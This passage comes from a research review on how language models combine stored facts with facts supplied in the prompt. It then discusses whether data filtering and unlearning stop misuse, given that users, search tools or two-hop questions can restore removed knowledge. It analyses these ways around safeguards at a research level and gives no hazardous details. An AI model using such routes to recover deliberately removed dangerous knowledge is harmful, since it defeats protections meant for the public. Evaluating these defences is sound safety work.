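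This may explain why Llama 3 8B could answer questions about Nadia but not about Russ. Ordinary text probably uses facts about Scala as second steps often, which would put Nadia in the second row. Held-out chains like Russ's belong in the last row, because neither fact had ever been part of a two-hop example. The same is true of the unexposed people in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. This explanation is an inference, because nobody has checked which facts served as second steps in Llama's pretraining.

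#### Inside the 8-layer model

Zhang and colleagues found that the model represented the bridge entity by layer 5, and they tested whether it did so consistently. In a two-hop question, they replaced the layer-5 vector for the bridge entity with one for the same entity taken from a different fact. In the Russ example, this would be like taking "Hay" from a sentence about whose boss he is. Early in training, the swap usually made the model answer incorrectly. Later, the model still answered correctly after the swap, at first only when the new vector came from a practised fact and then also when it came from an unpractised one. These two changes coincided with the rise in accuracy in the first two rows of the table. Accuracy dropped when the researchers replaced the vector with random noise, so the model did depend on that vector.

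The lower layers therefore worked even for unpractised first facts. The problem with unpractised second facts was above layer 5. When the model answers a single-fact question about Hay's birthplace, its lower layers find "Showing", and the upper layers only have to turn that result into a word. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find Hay, so the upper layers have to look up his birthplace, which training on single facts never taught them to do.

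Two tests support this account:

- For single facts, multiplying the layer-5 vector by one fixed matrix predicted the final vector almost perfectly, so the upper layers were doing something very simple. The same method worked much less well for two-hop questions.
- In single-fact questions, the researchers stopped layers 6–8 from using attention to look back at the entity, and accuracy barely changed. When they stopped the same layers from looking back at the bridge entity in two-hop questions, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

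#### Repairing it with loops

Zhang and colleagues then trained layers 6–8 directly on the unpractised facts, presenting them as layer-5 vectors instead of words. Accuracy rose substantially in both failing groups, although this training contained no two-hop questions about those facts.

A looped model solves the problem more neatly by using the same weights in its top four layers as in its bottom four, so it effectively runs the same layers twice. The top layers can then look up anything the bottom layers can. These models reached 97% when only the second fact was unpractised and 84% when both were. On chains written in natural language from Wikidata facts, they reached 79% and 66% in the same two cases.

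Looping also made the two forms of the bridge entity more similar. In the standard model, the vector for a recalled bridge entity at layer 5 had almost no similarity to the vector for the same entity read as input at layer 1 (a cosine similarity of −0.003, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction). In the looped model, the similarity was 0.81. This comparison is close to a direct measurement of the mismatch that Balesni and colleagues suspected, though in a much smaller model.

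### Storing every fact twice

If the upper layers need their own copy of each second fact, silent composition should take up extra space in the weights. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) tested this prediction. Earlier work had found that transformers can store about 2 bits of factual information per parameter, so the number of facts a model of a given size can handle is a clue to how it stores them.

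Their invented people each had 17 relations to other people, such as a boss and a mother. A model could answer two-hop questions about these relations in three ways, which need different amounts of storage:

| Method | Entries to store per person |
|---|---|
| memorise every two-hop answer | 17 × 17 = 289 |
| store each fact once in the lower layers and again in the upper layers | 2 × 17 = 34 |
| store each fact once and use the same lookup twice | 17 |

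The transformers had 250,000 to 15 million parameters and were trained on facts about up to 250,000 people. Their capacity fitted the middle row best when they had to answer immediately, and the last row when they wrote out the bridge entity. Models therefore seem to need to learn each fact twice to answer immediately, but only once if they write out the bridge entity.

This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The researchers measured only about 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts, and the results for two-hop questions showed no clear trend. They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the bridge entity from a model's internal state, but these did no better on models that seemed to compose facts than on models that had memorised the answers.

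Johnston and colleagues agree with Zhang and colleagues that a model can't silently use a second fact that has never served as a second step. In Johnston and colleagues' experiments, a model also failed when the first fact had never served as a first step, whereas Zhang and colleagues' model eventually got over 80% of such questions right. The reason for the difference is unclear.

#### Training on every word

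Zhang and colleagues trained their model to predict only the final entity, but real language models are trained to predict every word. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared the two kinds of training. They created two separate groups of 500 entities and trained small models on all the single facts, but included two-hop sentences about only one group. The test questions were about the other group, so neither fact needed for an answer had appeared in a two-hop sentence during training.

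A standard 8-layer transformer and a plain looped one each answered at most 1.2% of these questions under either kind of training, so looping alone is not always enough. Zhang and Chen point out that looped models have succeeded when trained on many more two-hop examples. Zhang and Chen used two for every practised fact, while Zhang and colleagues used about seven.

They then built looped models that convert the bridge entity back into a word vector before the second pass. At its peak, the best-behaved version answered 99% of the test questions correctly when trained only on the answers. When they skipped the conversion and passed on the bridge entity as an ordinary internal state, accuracy never got above about 3%, even though that state still predicted the right bridge entity for at least 99.9% of the questions. The model had found the bridge entity but couldn't use that state for the next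 lookup.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* also trained the bridge entity to resemble an input word vector, but this didn't help. The results probably differ because the experiments used different layers. Zhang and Chen inserted the word vector at the bottom of the second pass, where the model normally receives word vectors. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* placed it at layer 24 of 28 in one model, where even a name the model has just read no longer looks like an input word.

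Training on every word made success less stable. Accuracy peaked at an average of 78% but fell to 49% by the end of training. Throughout the decline, the models could still recall both facts and usually found the right bridge entity. Inserting the correct word vector by hand raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points, so Zhang and Chen traced the decline to the second lookup, but they could not explain why it deteriorated. A bridge entity in the right form was necessary in their models, but it did not guarantee a correct answer.

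### What this predicts for the mixed cases

The table sets out what a model probably does in each mixed case and how well researchers have tested each step.

| Supplied fact | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| first (Nadia's favourite language is Scala) | "Scala" enters at the bottom layer as a word | follows from how transformers work |
| first | lower layers add stored facts about Scala at that position | tested on single-fact questions in older models |
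| first | attention links "Nadia's favourite language" in the question to "Scala" | similar matching tested with both facts in the prompt |
| first | the model retrieves Scala's creator for the entity it has just matched | inferred |
| second (Hay was born in Showing) | lower layers recall Hay from "Russ's spouse" | tested with both facts stored |
| second | attention matches the recalled Hay to the word "Hay" in the prompt | inferred |
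| second | the model copies "Showing" | similar copying tested with both facts in the prompt |

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* again has the closest test of what happens when the prompt supplies the first fact. It compared questions that described the bridge entity, for example as "the country of citizenship of" some person, with questions that named it. Three models correctly answered 3–6% of the questions that described the entity and 22–34% of those that named it. The scores are low partly because the author hadn't checked whether the models knew the second fact. When the question only described the entity, inserting the model's internal state for the correct entity in the lower or middle layers raised accuracy to 20–26%, but inserting it in the upper layers did little.

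On the questions about people like Nadia, Llama 3 8B scored 17% with ordinary fine-tuning and 67% when the real entity was named, which is close to the earlier estimate of 65%.

Both comparisons replace the description with the name, so the model doesn't have to find Scala in an earlier sentence about Nadia. They therefore don't test the step that joins the supplied fact to the question.

The order of the supplied fact and the question could matter for that step. If the sentence about Nadia comes first, the model processes "Scala" without information from the question about the language's creator. The lower layers may add the creator anyway, along with other well-known facts. They are less likely to add something obscure, such as the university where the creator studied. The model would then have to look that up in its upper layers, which may not hold it. Supplying the first fact should therefore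 help most when the second is well known, and putting the question first might help when the second is obscure. Nobody seems to have tested either prediction.

When the prompt gives Hay's birthplace, the model doesn't need a copy of that fact in its upper layers, which avoids the main problem that Zhang and colleagues found. But the recalled Hay must be similar enough to the written "Hay" for attention to connect them. Zhang and colleagues' swaps show that a model can represent an entity in the same way whichever fact led to it, but they compared recalled entities only with one another, not with names in a prompt. The match could also fail if the prompt refers to the entity in other words, such as "the French capital" when the model recalls Paris.

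If this reasoning is right, a supplied first fact should be easier to use silently than a supplied second one, as long as the model knows the other fact well. GPT-3's scores on RippleEdits are consistent with this, at about 90% when the first fact was supplied and 82% when the second was.

New facts added by fine-tuning show the opposite order. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* reports that fine-tuned models answered 26–30% of RippleEdits questions when the new fact came first and 76–80% when it came second. The second group had only 25–40 questions per model, but the gap is large. It fits the idea that fine-tuning teaches a model to say the new fact, which is all the last step requires when that fact comes second. So experiments on fine-tuned facts are a poor guide to which fact would be easier to use if supplied in the prompt.

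### Written reasoning puts the bridge entity in the prompt

When a model writes "Russ is married to Hay" before it answers, it solves the second-lookup problem. "Hay" is now part of the text, so it enters at the bottom layer on the next pass. The model can then look up Hay's birthplace in the same layers it uses to answer "In which city was Hay born?" It needs no second copy of the fact, and no state has to serve as both the output of one lookup and the input to the next.

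Back-patching, looped layers, and Zhang and Chen's word vectors all send the intermediate result back to layers that can use it. Written reasoning does this through the text, so it works without any change to the model's layers.

The results from Johnston and colleagues fit this explanation. With written reasoning, their small models could always use a fact as the second step, even if it had never filled that role in training. But they always failed when the starting person had not appeared first in any two-hop training question. Written reasoning made the second lookup easy, but the models still had to learn to do the first one.

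A theoretical result shows how much writing down an intermediate step can help a model combine its prompt with its weights. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani et al., 2026) analyses prompts such as "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?" The model must work out from the examples that the relation is nationality, then retrieve Curie's nationality from its weights. The paper proves that a one-layer transformer can learn to do this with at least 99% accuracy if it first writes down the relation, which lets the single layer do the work in two passes. Without training on that step, it can't get more than a third right. The transformer studied is far simpler than a real language model, and its stored facts were built in by hand. The prompt also helps it choose a relation instead of supplying one link of a chain.

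Written reasoning should help in both mixed cases because it puts the intermediate result into the text. When the prompt supplies the second fact, the model can write "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and then find "Paris" in the premise by ordinary text matching. When the prompt supplies the first fact, the model can write that Nadia's favourite language is Scala and then answer a simple question about Scala.

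Supplied facts are therefore easier to use than stored ones mainly when the model answers without writing out its reasoning. Detkov and colleagues, for example, measured this advantage with reasoning switched off. Some recent models, such as GPT-6 Astra, need written steps less often.

Even with written reasoning, a model may follow its memory when the prompt contradicts it, as GPT-4o often did. It also can only write down a bridge entity that it can recall. If it never learned whom Russ married, the name has to come from the prompt.

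## Filtered and unlearned models given the missing information

A model may not know whom Russ married because its developer filtered the fact out of the training data or used unlearning to remove it from the trained model. A user who knows the spouse's name can still type it into the prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) named this problem in *UnUnlearning* and argued that no removal method can prevent it.

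### Why perfect removal is not enough

Their example is a model that must not reason about tigers. It has learned that an animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, that a big, striped cat is a tiger, and that a big, striped animal that gallops is a zebra. The developer removes the concept of a tiger completely. The model retains the concept of a cat, as well as "big" and "striped", which are part of its definition of a zebra. If a user writes that a tiger is a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. The developer could also remove "striped", but the model would get worse at reasoning about zebras.

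In this mixed case, the model works out whether a tiger has a tail by combining a fact from the prompt, that a tiger is a cat, with a fact from its weights, that cats have tails. The fact from the prompt comes first, which should be the easier order.

The argument holds for perfect unlearning because researchers define unlearning as exact if nobody could distinguish the result from a model trained without the removed data. Unlearning can therefore do no better than never training on the data. If a user can explain tigers to a model that never saw the data, neither better unlearning nor data filtering will help. Shumailov and colleagues define ununlearning to cover both removed knowledge and knowledge the model never learned.

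They ran no experiments, and their argument depends on the empirical premise that the model can combine the new definition with what it still knows. In 2024 they considered this ability ubiquitous, though they granted that models can't do every task from a description alone. Results on mixed cases suggest that the ability varies a good deal with the model and the question.

### An open-book test of filtered models

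In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested part of the argument by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on ordinary data and others on data without documents about areas of biology that people could misuse. The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a keyword list. The strongest version removed all flagged documents, 8.4% of those in the main phase of training and 9.4% in the final phase. A weaker version used a classifier to check the flagged documents in the final phase and kept those classified as harmless.

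The researchers tested the models with public questions that are not hazardous but serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The filtered models scored close to chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, which can sometimes be answered without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46% on the original set, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

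For the open-book test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Its instructions were to write questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. When the prompt included the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one performed well. Filtering had removed the knowledge from the models' weights but had not stopped them from using it when the prompt supplied it.

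O'Brien and colleagues then added circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a topic. It trains small additions to several layers to make the model's internal activity on the unwanted topic point in a direction unrelated to the original, while keeping its activity on other text the same. Filtered models with circuit breaking often failed the open-book questions even though the prompt contained the answer. The two methods complement each other because filtering limits which facts the model stores, and circuit breaking hinders its use of facts supplied in the prompt. None of the combined defences withstood every attack the researchers tried.

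### Reading an answer and composing with a fact

An open-book test puts the answer in the prompt, so it measures reading. Suppose a developer has removed every document that credits the song "Imagine" to John Lennon from the training data. An open-book test would put "John Lennon performed Imagine" in the prompt and ask who performed the song. A test of composition would supply the same sentence but ask for the performer's spouse, so the model would have to use Lennon's name to recall Yoko Ono from its weights.

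The instructions for writing the questions required the abstract to make each answer trivial for a non-expert, so the questions were not supposed to require background knowledge. The multiple-choice format makes the task easier still, because a model can pick the option whose words best match the abstract, without understanding much of either.

Even so, the models could have scored poorly on the open-book test, because a model whose training data rarely included a field's vocabulary might be unable to follow an abstract. Their good scores show that they could at least find an answer in such a text, but not that they could connect the answer to anything stored in their weights.

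The result for circuit breaking is more informative about the mixed case, because a model that cannot report a fact from a passage probably cannot take a further step from that fact either. This is an inference, because O'Brien and colleagues did not ask questions that required a further step.

*Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) draws the same distinction in a different setting. It studies whether models accept a false claim in a passage, such as that the BBC develops macOS. Repeating the claim is weak evidence that the model has adopted it. A better test is to ask in which country the company that developed macOS is based, since that question does not name the BBC and the model has to recall where the BBC is. The researchers kept only questions for which the model could recall the second fact, in this case the BBC's location, without help. These models had not had any knowledge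 removed, so the claim about the BBC conflicted with their stored memory that Apple develops macOS. O'Brien and colleagues could still have used questions of this kind in their test.

### What a filter removes besides the fact

In Shumailov and colleagues' example, the model loses only what it learned about tigers and keeps everything about cats. Real filters are less precise. One that removed every document mentioning "Imagine" would also remove much of what the model could have learned about Lennon, perhaps including his marriage. In that case, the model would have nothing to connect the missing sentence to when the prompt supplied it.

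Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, show that a familiar word helps a model little when the model lacks knowledge of the word's field. They filtered medicine out of the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, removing single tokens as well as whole documents. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. On commonly searched health questions, Claude Sonnet 4 judged the models trained with token filtering at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model. These models used medical terms, but almost always wrongly, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

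The questions named the conditions, much as a supplied first fact names the bridge entity, but the names helped little because the weights held so few facts about those conditions. Rathi and Radford did not supply passages explaining the terms, so their results don't show whether these models could have read an answer from the prompt.

Rathi and Radford filtered tokens in two ways. They either replaced every medical token with a blank marker, or left the medical tokens in the text but did not train the model to predict them. With the second method, the model still read the medical tokens while learning to predict the words around them, and Rathi and Radford point out that it might learn something about their meaning from this. If so, it might also make better use of a medical fact in the prompt, though nobody seems to have tested this.

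For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did. The more precise filter therefore leaves the model more helpful for biology, but it also leaves more neighbouring knowledge that a supplied fact could connect with.

The closest harmless comparison of a filtered and an unfiltered model is in *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), which describes language models trained only on text from before 1931. That text contains nothing about digital computers. Each model has a modern counterpart with the same design, trained on web pages. The researchers put examples of Python functions in the prompt and gave every model 100 attempts at each new programming problem.

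The older-text models did far worse, though they improved slowly with scale. Their correct programs were all simple one-line solutions or small changes to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that moves each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model changed a plus to a minus to produce the function that moves them back. This may be a small case of combining supplied code with stored knowledge, if the model had learned some general concept of undoing an operation.

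The comparison has two weaknesses as evidence about missing facts. The models lacked an entire field, so one or two examples could hardly make up for it. Their training text was also worse, because machines had transcribed it from old printed pages. In a separate test, training on raw machine transcriptions was only 30% as efficient as training on human ones, and basic cleaning raised that to 70%. Transcription errors may therefore explain some of the gap in programming.

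Filters can also miss facts they were meant to remove, so a developer can't assume that those facts are gone. The largest of these models had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, both from after its supposed cut-off.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have filtered one fact of a chain out of the training data, kept the other, supplied the missing fact in the prompt and compared the result with an unfiltered model. Researchers could do this with harmless facts. The invented people in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* would suit this test because the experimenters wrote all the training text and know what it contains.

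They would train two models on the same biographies, but leave out of one model's training text who some people's friends are. Both models would still learn the friends' birthdays. The question would be when a person's friend was born:

| Model | Prompt | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| filtered | question only | whether the filter worked, since the model should only be able to guess |
| filtered | question, the missing friendship and decoys | how well the model joins the supplied fact to the stored birthday |
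| unfiltered | question only | how well the model composes two stored facts |
| unfiltered | question, the same friendship and decoys | how well it does with this prompt when nothing is missing from its weights |

The second and fourth rows matter most. Suppose the unfiltered model scores 70% with the friendship in the prompt. If the filtered model scores 68%, supplying the fact has almost completely undone the filtering. If it scores 30%, the filter has weakened the model's ability to use the fact as well as to recall it. The researchers would also ask for each friend's birthday directly, to check that both models had learned it equally well.

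A second version would remove the birthdays and keep the friendships, so the prompt would supply the second fact. Very small models might first need training on questions with facts in the prompt, as Talmor and colleagues' model did.

Tests with invented facts answer part of the question. A made-up property is as absent from a model's training as a perfectly filtered fact, but Talmor and colleagues' model could still use rules about such properties. These tests don't measure the damage a filter does to related knowledge.

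O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models, so a first comparison would need no new training. But it would be hard to find chains with exactly one missing fact, because their filter removed a broad topic.

### Unlearned models that cannot use what they read

Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) found in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* that unlearning often stops a model from using the removed facts even when the prompt contains them. O'Brien and colleagues did not find this effect with filtering alone.

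Researchers fine-tuned two models on profiles of invented authors, then used six unlearning methods to remove 5% of the profiles. They asked about the removed facts both with and without the correct answer in the prompt. All six methods made the models worse at answering when the prompt contained the answer. For example, one prompt stated that an author, Hina Ameen, grew up in Karachi. A model unlearned with NPO replied that she grew up in Tokyo, and one unlearned with RMU produced meaningless syllables.

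The table gives results for the three methods that Peng and colleagues tried to repair, as scores from 0 to 1 that another language model assigned:

| Method | Model | No help | Answer in the prompt | Answer in the prompt, after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | Gemma 2B | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| NPO | Qwen3 8B | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| RMU | Gemma 2B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| RMU | Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
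| UNDIAL | Gemma 2B | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| UNDIAL | Qwen3 8B | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

RMU pushes the model's internal activity on the unwanted text towards a random direction. It removed the facts most thoroughly but did the most damage to reading. NPO treats the removed answers as examples to avoid. UNDIAL trains the model towards altered answers instead of penalising the original ones. It left reading most intact but left more of the facts in memory. Peng and colleagues explain that a penalty on certain content can also affect cases where that content appears in the prompt.

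Their repair, called context-aware unlearning, adds a third part to the quantity that training reduces:

training loss = −a × (loss on the removed facts) + b × (loss on other facts) + c × (distance from the original model's answers when the prompt supplies a removed fact)

The weights a, b and c set the balance between the three parts. The first part makes the model worse at recalling the removed facts, and the second protects everything else. The third keeps the model's answers close to those of the original model whenever the fact is in the prompt. Closeness here means a low Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

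The repair brought every score in the last column to at least 0.95. It had little effect on recall without help, though NPO's recall scores rose by 0.06 on both models. The training paired the removed facts with their passages, and the test seems to have used the same pairs, so some of the gain may come from training on the test material. The repaired models also did better than the unrepaired ones when the researchers put the answer in longer, noisier text.

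Again, nearly all of these results show the model reading the answer from the prompt. In one variation, the prompt described an author's given name, middle name and surname separately, and after the repair the RMU model assembled the full name. But this was a single example, and the prompt still contained everything needed. We don't know whether context-aware unlearning restores the ability to combine a supplied fact with a stored one.

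### Removed facts that a search tool finds

A user doesn't have to know the missing fact if the model can look it up. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, gave search and other tools to models after unlearning with NPO. The scores below measure how much of the correct answer's wording the models reproduced:

| Removed knowledge | Before unlearning, no tools | After unlearning, no tools | After unlearning, with tools |
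|---|---|---|---|
| the contents of books | 37.9 | 9.7 | 29.8 |
| facts about public figures | 57.7 | 44.6 | 68.6 |

On public figures, the unlearned model with tools did better than the original model without them. This fits Peng and colleagues' finding that NPO leaves most of a model's reading ability intact. A model unlearned with RMU might have gained much less, but Chen and colleagues did not test that method.

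They then trained the models in the opposite direction from Peng and colleagues. A second round of training penalised both attempts to look up the removed facts and answers that revealed them. This lowered the score from 68.6 to 47.5, so the tools still recovered some of the removed facts.

A company that also runs the search tool can remove the documents from the collection the tool searches. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that copies can remain in search indexes and stored responses, so the company would have to check those too.

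### When the missing fact is still in the weights

An unlearned model may keep a fact that it no longer gives when asked. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* with two-hop questions that did not supply the removed fact. For example, after removing the fact that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, they would ask on which continent he held citizenship. A model that answers "Europe" may still be using France as an intermediate step, although it could also be guessing from his name.

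They tried six methods on three models and measured what share of its original accuracy each model lost. In 10 of the 18 combinations, the loss was smaller on two-hop questions of this kind than on direct questions. One method made Qwen3 14B lose 80% of its accuracy on direct questions but only 67% on two-hop ones. In the other eight combinations, the loss was larger on two-hop questions, so asking them is not a reliable way to get around unlearning, but a model's failure on a direct question does not prove that the fact is gone.

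This makes unlearned models a poor choice for the missing experiment. If such a model answered correctly once the prompt supplied the fact, the prompt might only have restored knowledge still in its weights. A filtered model avoids this problem, as long as the filter removed all the relevant training data.

Filtering is also harder to reverse. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, note that further training quickly restores unlearned knowledge but takes longer to teach a model what a filter removed, although *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes that the missing information alone explains the difference. Glarou and Jaggi made relearning harder still by combining a filter with active suppression during pretraining. A model trained that way might have trouble using facts supplied in the prompt, as unlearned models do, because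 its training also pushed it away from the topic. Ordinary filtering doesn't push the model away from the topic, so the model lacks the fact but still uses it when the prompt supplies it.

### A fault for some users and a protection against others

RMU and circuit breaking both work by disrupting a model's internal processing of a topic, and can stop the model from using a passage about that topic. Peng and colleagues treated this as a defect and repaired it, while O'Brien and colleagues valued it as an extra layer of defence.

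They disagree because they want to remove facts for different reasons. Peng and colleagues are concerned with copyrighted books and personal records, where the problem is that the model stores the information. A person may have a legal right to have their income deleted from a model and still want help with a tax form that states it. If the model then gets the figure wrong, unlearning has harmed someone it was meant to protect. With hazardous knowledge, the problem is that someone could use it to cause harm, and it makes little difference whether the information came from the weights or the prompt.

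Suppressing a whole topic also affects people with good reasons to ask about it. A researcher who pastes in a paper on a restricted topic would get the same poor answers as someone planning to misuse the information, because the suppression depends on the subject, not the person's intentions.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a use for models that lack certain knowledge but can still read about it. A company could keep the removed knowledge in a separate database and connect the model to it only for users it trusts. However, the company could not stop other users from supplying the same information themselves, and anyone who can download the model could connect it to any source they like.

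## Does removing one fact from a chain prevent misuse?

O'Brien and colleagues started from the intuition that even a model that never refuses a request is unlikely to help with something dangerous if it knows nothing about it. For a single fact in a chain, this becomes an argument with four premises:

1. The harmful task requires the fact.
2. The filtered model does not have the fact.
3. The model cannot work the fact out from what it does know.
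4. Nobody supplies the fact.

If all four premises are true, the model cannot complete the chain, however well it combines facts, because one of the facts is missing. Its ability to combine facts starts to matter once the fourth premise fails.

### Absent facts and unconnected facts

This argument is easy to confuse with a much weaker one, that a model is safe because it can't combine the two facts, even when neither is missing from its weights.

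Suppose one model never learned whom Russ married, while another learned separately that Russ married Hay and where Hay was born. Both may give the same wrong answer when asked where Russ's spouse was born. But the second model will often answer correctly if the user adds "think step by step", even if the user knows neither fact and doesn't realize the question has two parts. A model's failure to combine facts without writing out its reasoning therefore protects only against users who make it answer immediately, and someone planning misuse has no reason to do that.

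A model can't recover a name missing from its weights by writing out its reasoning, so removing a fact does protect against misuse until someone supplies it. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), which warns that filtering could also be used to suppress information, makes the general point that a model cannot produce what its pretraining lacked unless later training or the prompt provides it.

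### Does the task need the fact, and does the model lack it?

Removing one fact from a chain may not prevent misuse, because the model may be able to reach the answer another way. For example, a model that doesn't know whom Russ married could still find his wife's birthplace in a list of people from Showing that mentions "Russ's wife". A developer who removes one fact has to be sure that the model can't reach the answer without it.

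Filters also miss some of the text they are meant to remove. In its 2025 filtering experiment, Anthropic found that its best classifier needed too much compute to run over all the training text, so it used a much smaller one. Even scattered fragments that get past a filter can teach a model something. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents.

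According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of the training data of its open-weight model, which anyone can download. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite a later test that found this filtering ineffective. They conclude that filtering works best on whole scientific or engineering fields and has not given durable protection on niche topics. This suggests that filtering out a single fact may not give durable protection either, since one fact is a very narrow topic.

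In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general programming. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's internal hacking benchmark, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the safety measures. It still beat its predecessor. The model may have kept its hacking ability because the filter missed documents, or because ordinary programming teaches much of the same skill.

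Rathi and Radford found that filtering medical text from training data worked better at larger scale, even though larger models might be expected to learn more from whatever a filter misses. At 1.8 billion parameters, their best filter left a model as weak on medical text as an unfiltered one trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to reducing computation by a factor of only about 30.

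### Can the model work the fact out?

A model can sometimes infer a deleted fact from others. If a developer deletes every statement that Euler died at 76 but leaves his dates of birth and death, the model can still calculate his age at death. But if the developer removes every mention of Russ's marriage to Hay, the model can't infer it from other facts. Technical knowledge lies somewhere between these cases, because people worked out much of it from general principles and a model might be able to do the same.

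A commenter on *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (O'Brien, 2026), a series of posts by the lead author of Deep Ignorance, argues that a user could describe the result they want without naming it, and a capable model might reconstruct the missing knowledge from general science. The commenter argues that a developer could prevent this only by removing the general science too, or by making the model worse at reasoning. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether a model can develop dangerous abilities from training data that passed a filter. They note that language models have shown a surprising ability to infer general knowledge from scattered pieces of training text.

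A model built for a narrow task loses less usefulness when the surrounding science is removed. At a parliamentary hearing in October 2026, the British MP Sarah Edwards asked why models for specific public-sector tasks need training on "everything in the world". A general assistant, or one meant to help scientists, would lose much more. This third premise is also likely to weaken as models improve, because better reasoning lets a model derive more from the same facts.

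### How often can someone supply the fact?

Suppose a developer wants to stop a model from telling people where Russ's spouse was born, and successfully filters out every document that says whom Russ married. Three invented numbers then determine what the filter achieves:

- b is the unfiltered model's success rate.
- c is the filtered model's success rate once the prompt supplies the fact.
- q is the chance that a user can supply it.

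If nobody succeeds without the fact, the filtered model's overall success rate is q × c. The filter therefore cuts success by

(b − qc) ÷ b = 1 − qc/b

Suppose b and c are both 0.9 and 1,000 people ask the question. The unfiltered model answers 900 correctly. If 5% of the users can name Hay, the filtered model answers 45 correctly, a 95% reduction. If 80% can name Hay, the same filtered model answers 720 correctly, a reduction of only 20%.

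Experiments on composition inform c. They might show, for instance, that a filtered model can use the supplied fact only half as well as the 0.9 above:

| Chance that a user can supply the fact | Cut in success if c = 0.9 | Cut in success if c = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 97.5% |
| 80% | 20% | 60% |

The value of c hardly matters when few users can supply the missing fact, but it matters a great deal when most can. The position of the missing fact then matters too, because a supplied second fact is probably harder for the model to use than a supplied first one.

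The same experiments don't measure q, because putting the missing fact in every prompt sets q to 1. The open-book results for filtered models therefore show what happens after the fourth premise has failed, not how often it fails. To estimate q, a developer would have to know how widely the fact is published, who wants it and what else those people can use. The relevant users are those who would misuse the answer, and they are likely to search harder than average.

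Other AI systems raise q as well. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that AI may help users restore abilities that developers filtered out of specialised biology tools. If another company offers an equally capable model without the filter, the user can ask that one instead of repairing the filtered one.

The formula also assumes that the first three premises hold. If the filtered model succeeds 30% of the time without any help, because it guesses, finds another route or works out the fact, the total at q = 0.05 becomes

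0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.33

The cut falls from 95% to 63%. A leaky filter can therefore do as much damage to the argument as a well-informed user.

### Measuring b and c in the same way

A developer could get almost any answer from this formula by measuring b and c under different conditions. Suppose the unfiltered model scores b = 0.9 with written reasoning, and the filtered model scores c = 0.3 when it has the fact but must answer immediately. At q = 0.8, the filter seems to cut success by 73%. But users can let the filtered model reason in writing too, and if that raises c to 0.9, the real cut is 20%.

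The opposite mistake can make a filter look harmful. If b = 0.4 comes from silent answers and c = 0.9 from written ones, the formula gives a cut of −80%, which wrongly suggests that filtering made the task easier.

Using one reasoning mode doesn't remove the problem entirely, because a model that answers silently often uses a supplied fact better than a stored one. Suppose it scores 0.4 from memory and 0.8 with the fact in the prompt, whether or not a filter was used in training. At q = 0.8, the filtered model succeeds 64% of the time, which is more than 0.4. But users of the unfiltered model could type in the same fact. If the 80% who know it do so, their model succeeds at a rate of

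0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72

The filter has cut success from 72% to 64%, a relative drop of about 11%. So a fair comparison gives both models the same users, with the same knowledge and the same freedom to reason in writing.

### When several facts are missing

Filtering a whole topic removes many facts, which should help more if the user needs to supply all of them. If each user has an 80% chance of knowing each of five missing facts, and these chances are independent, only about 33% of users (0.8⁵) know all five. With b and c still equal, the cut rises from 20% for one fact to 67% for five.

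People's knowledge of different facts is rarely independent in this way. Someone who has studied a subject probably knows most of its basic facts, and a single textbook may contain all five. If everyone who knows one of the facts knows the others, 80% of users can still supply all five, so removing five facts stops no more users than removing one.

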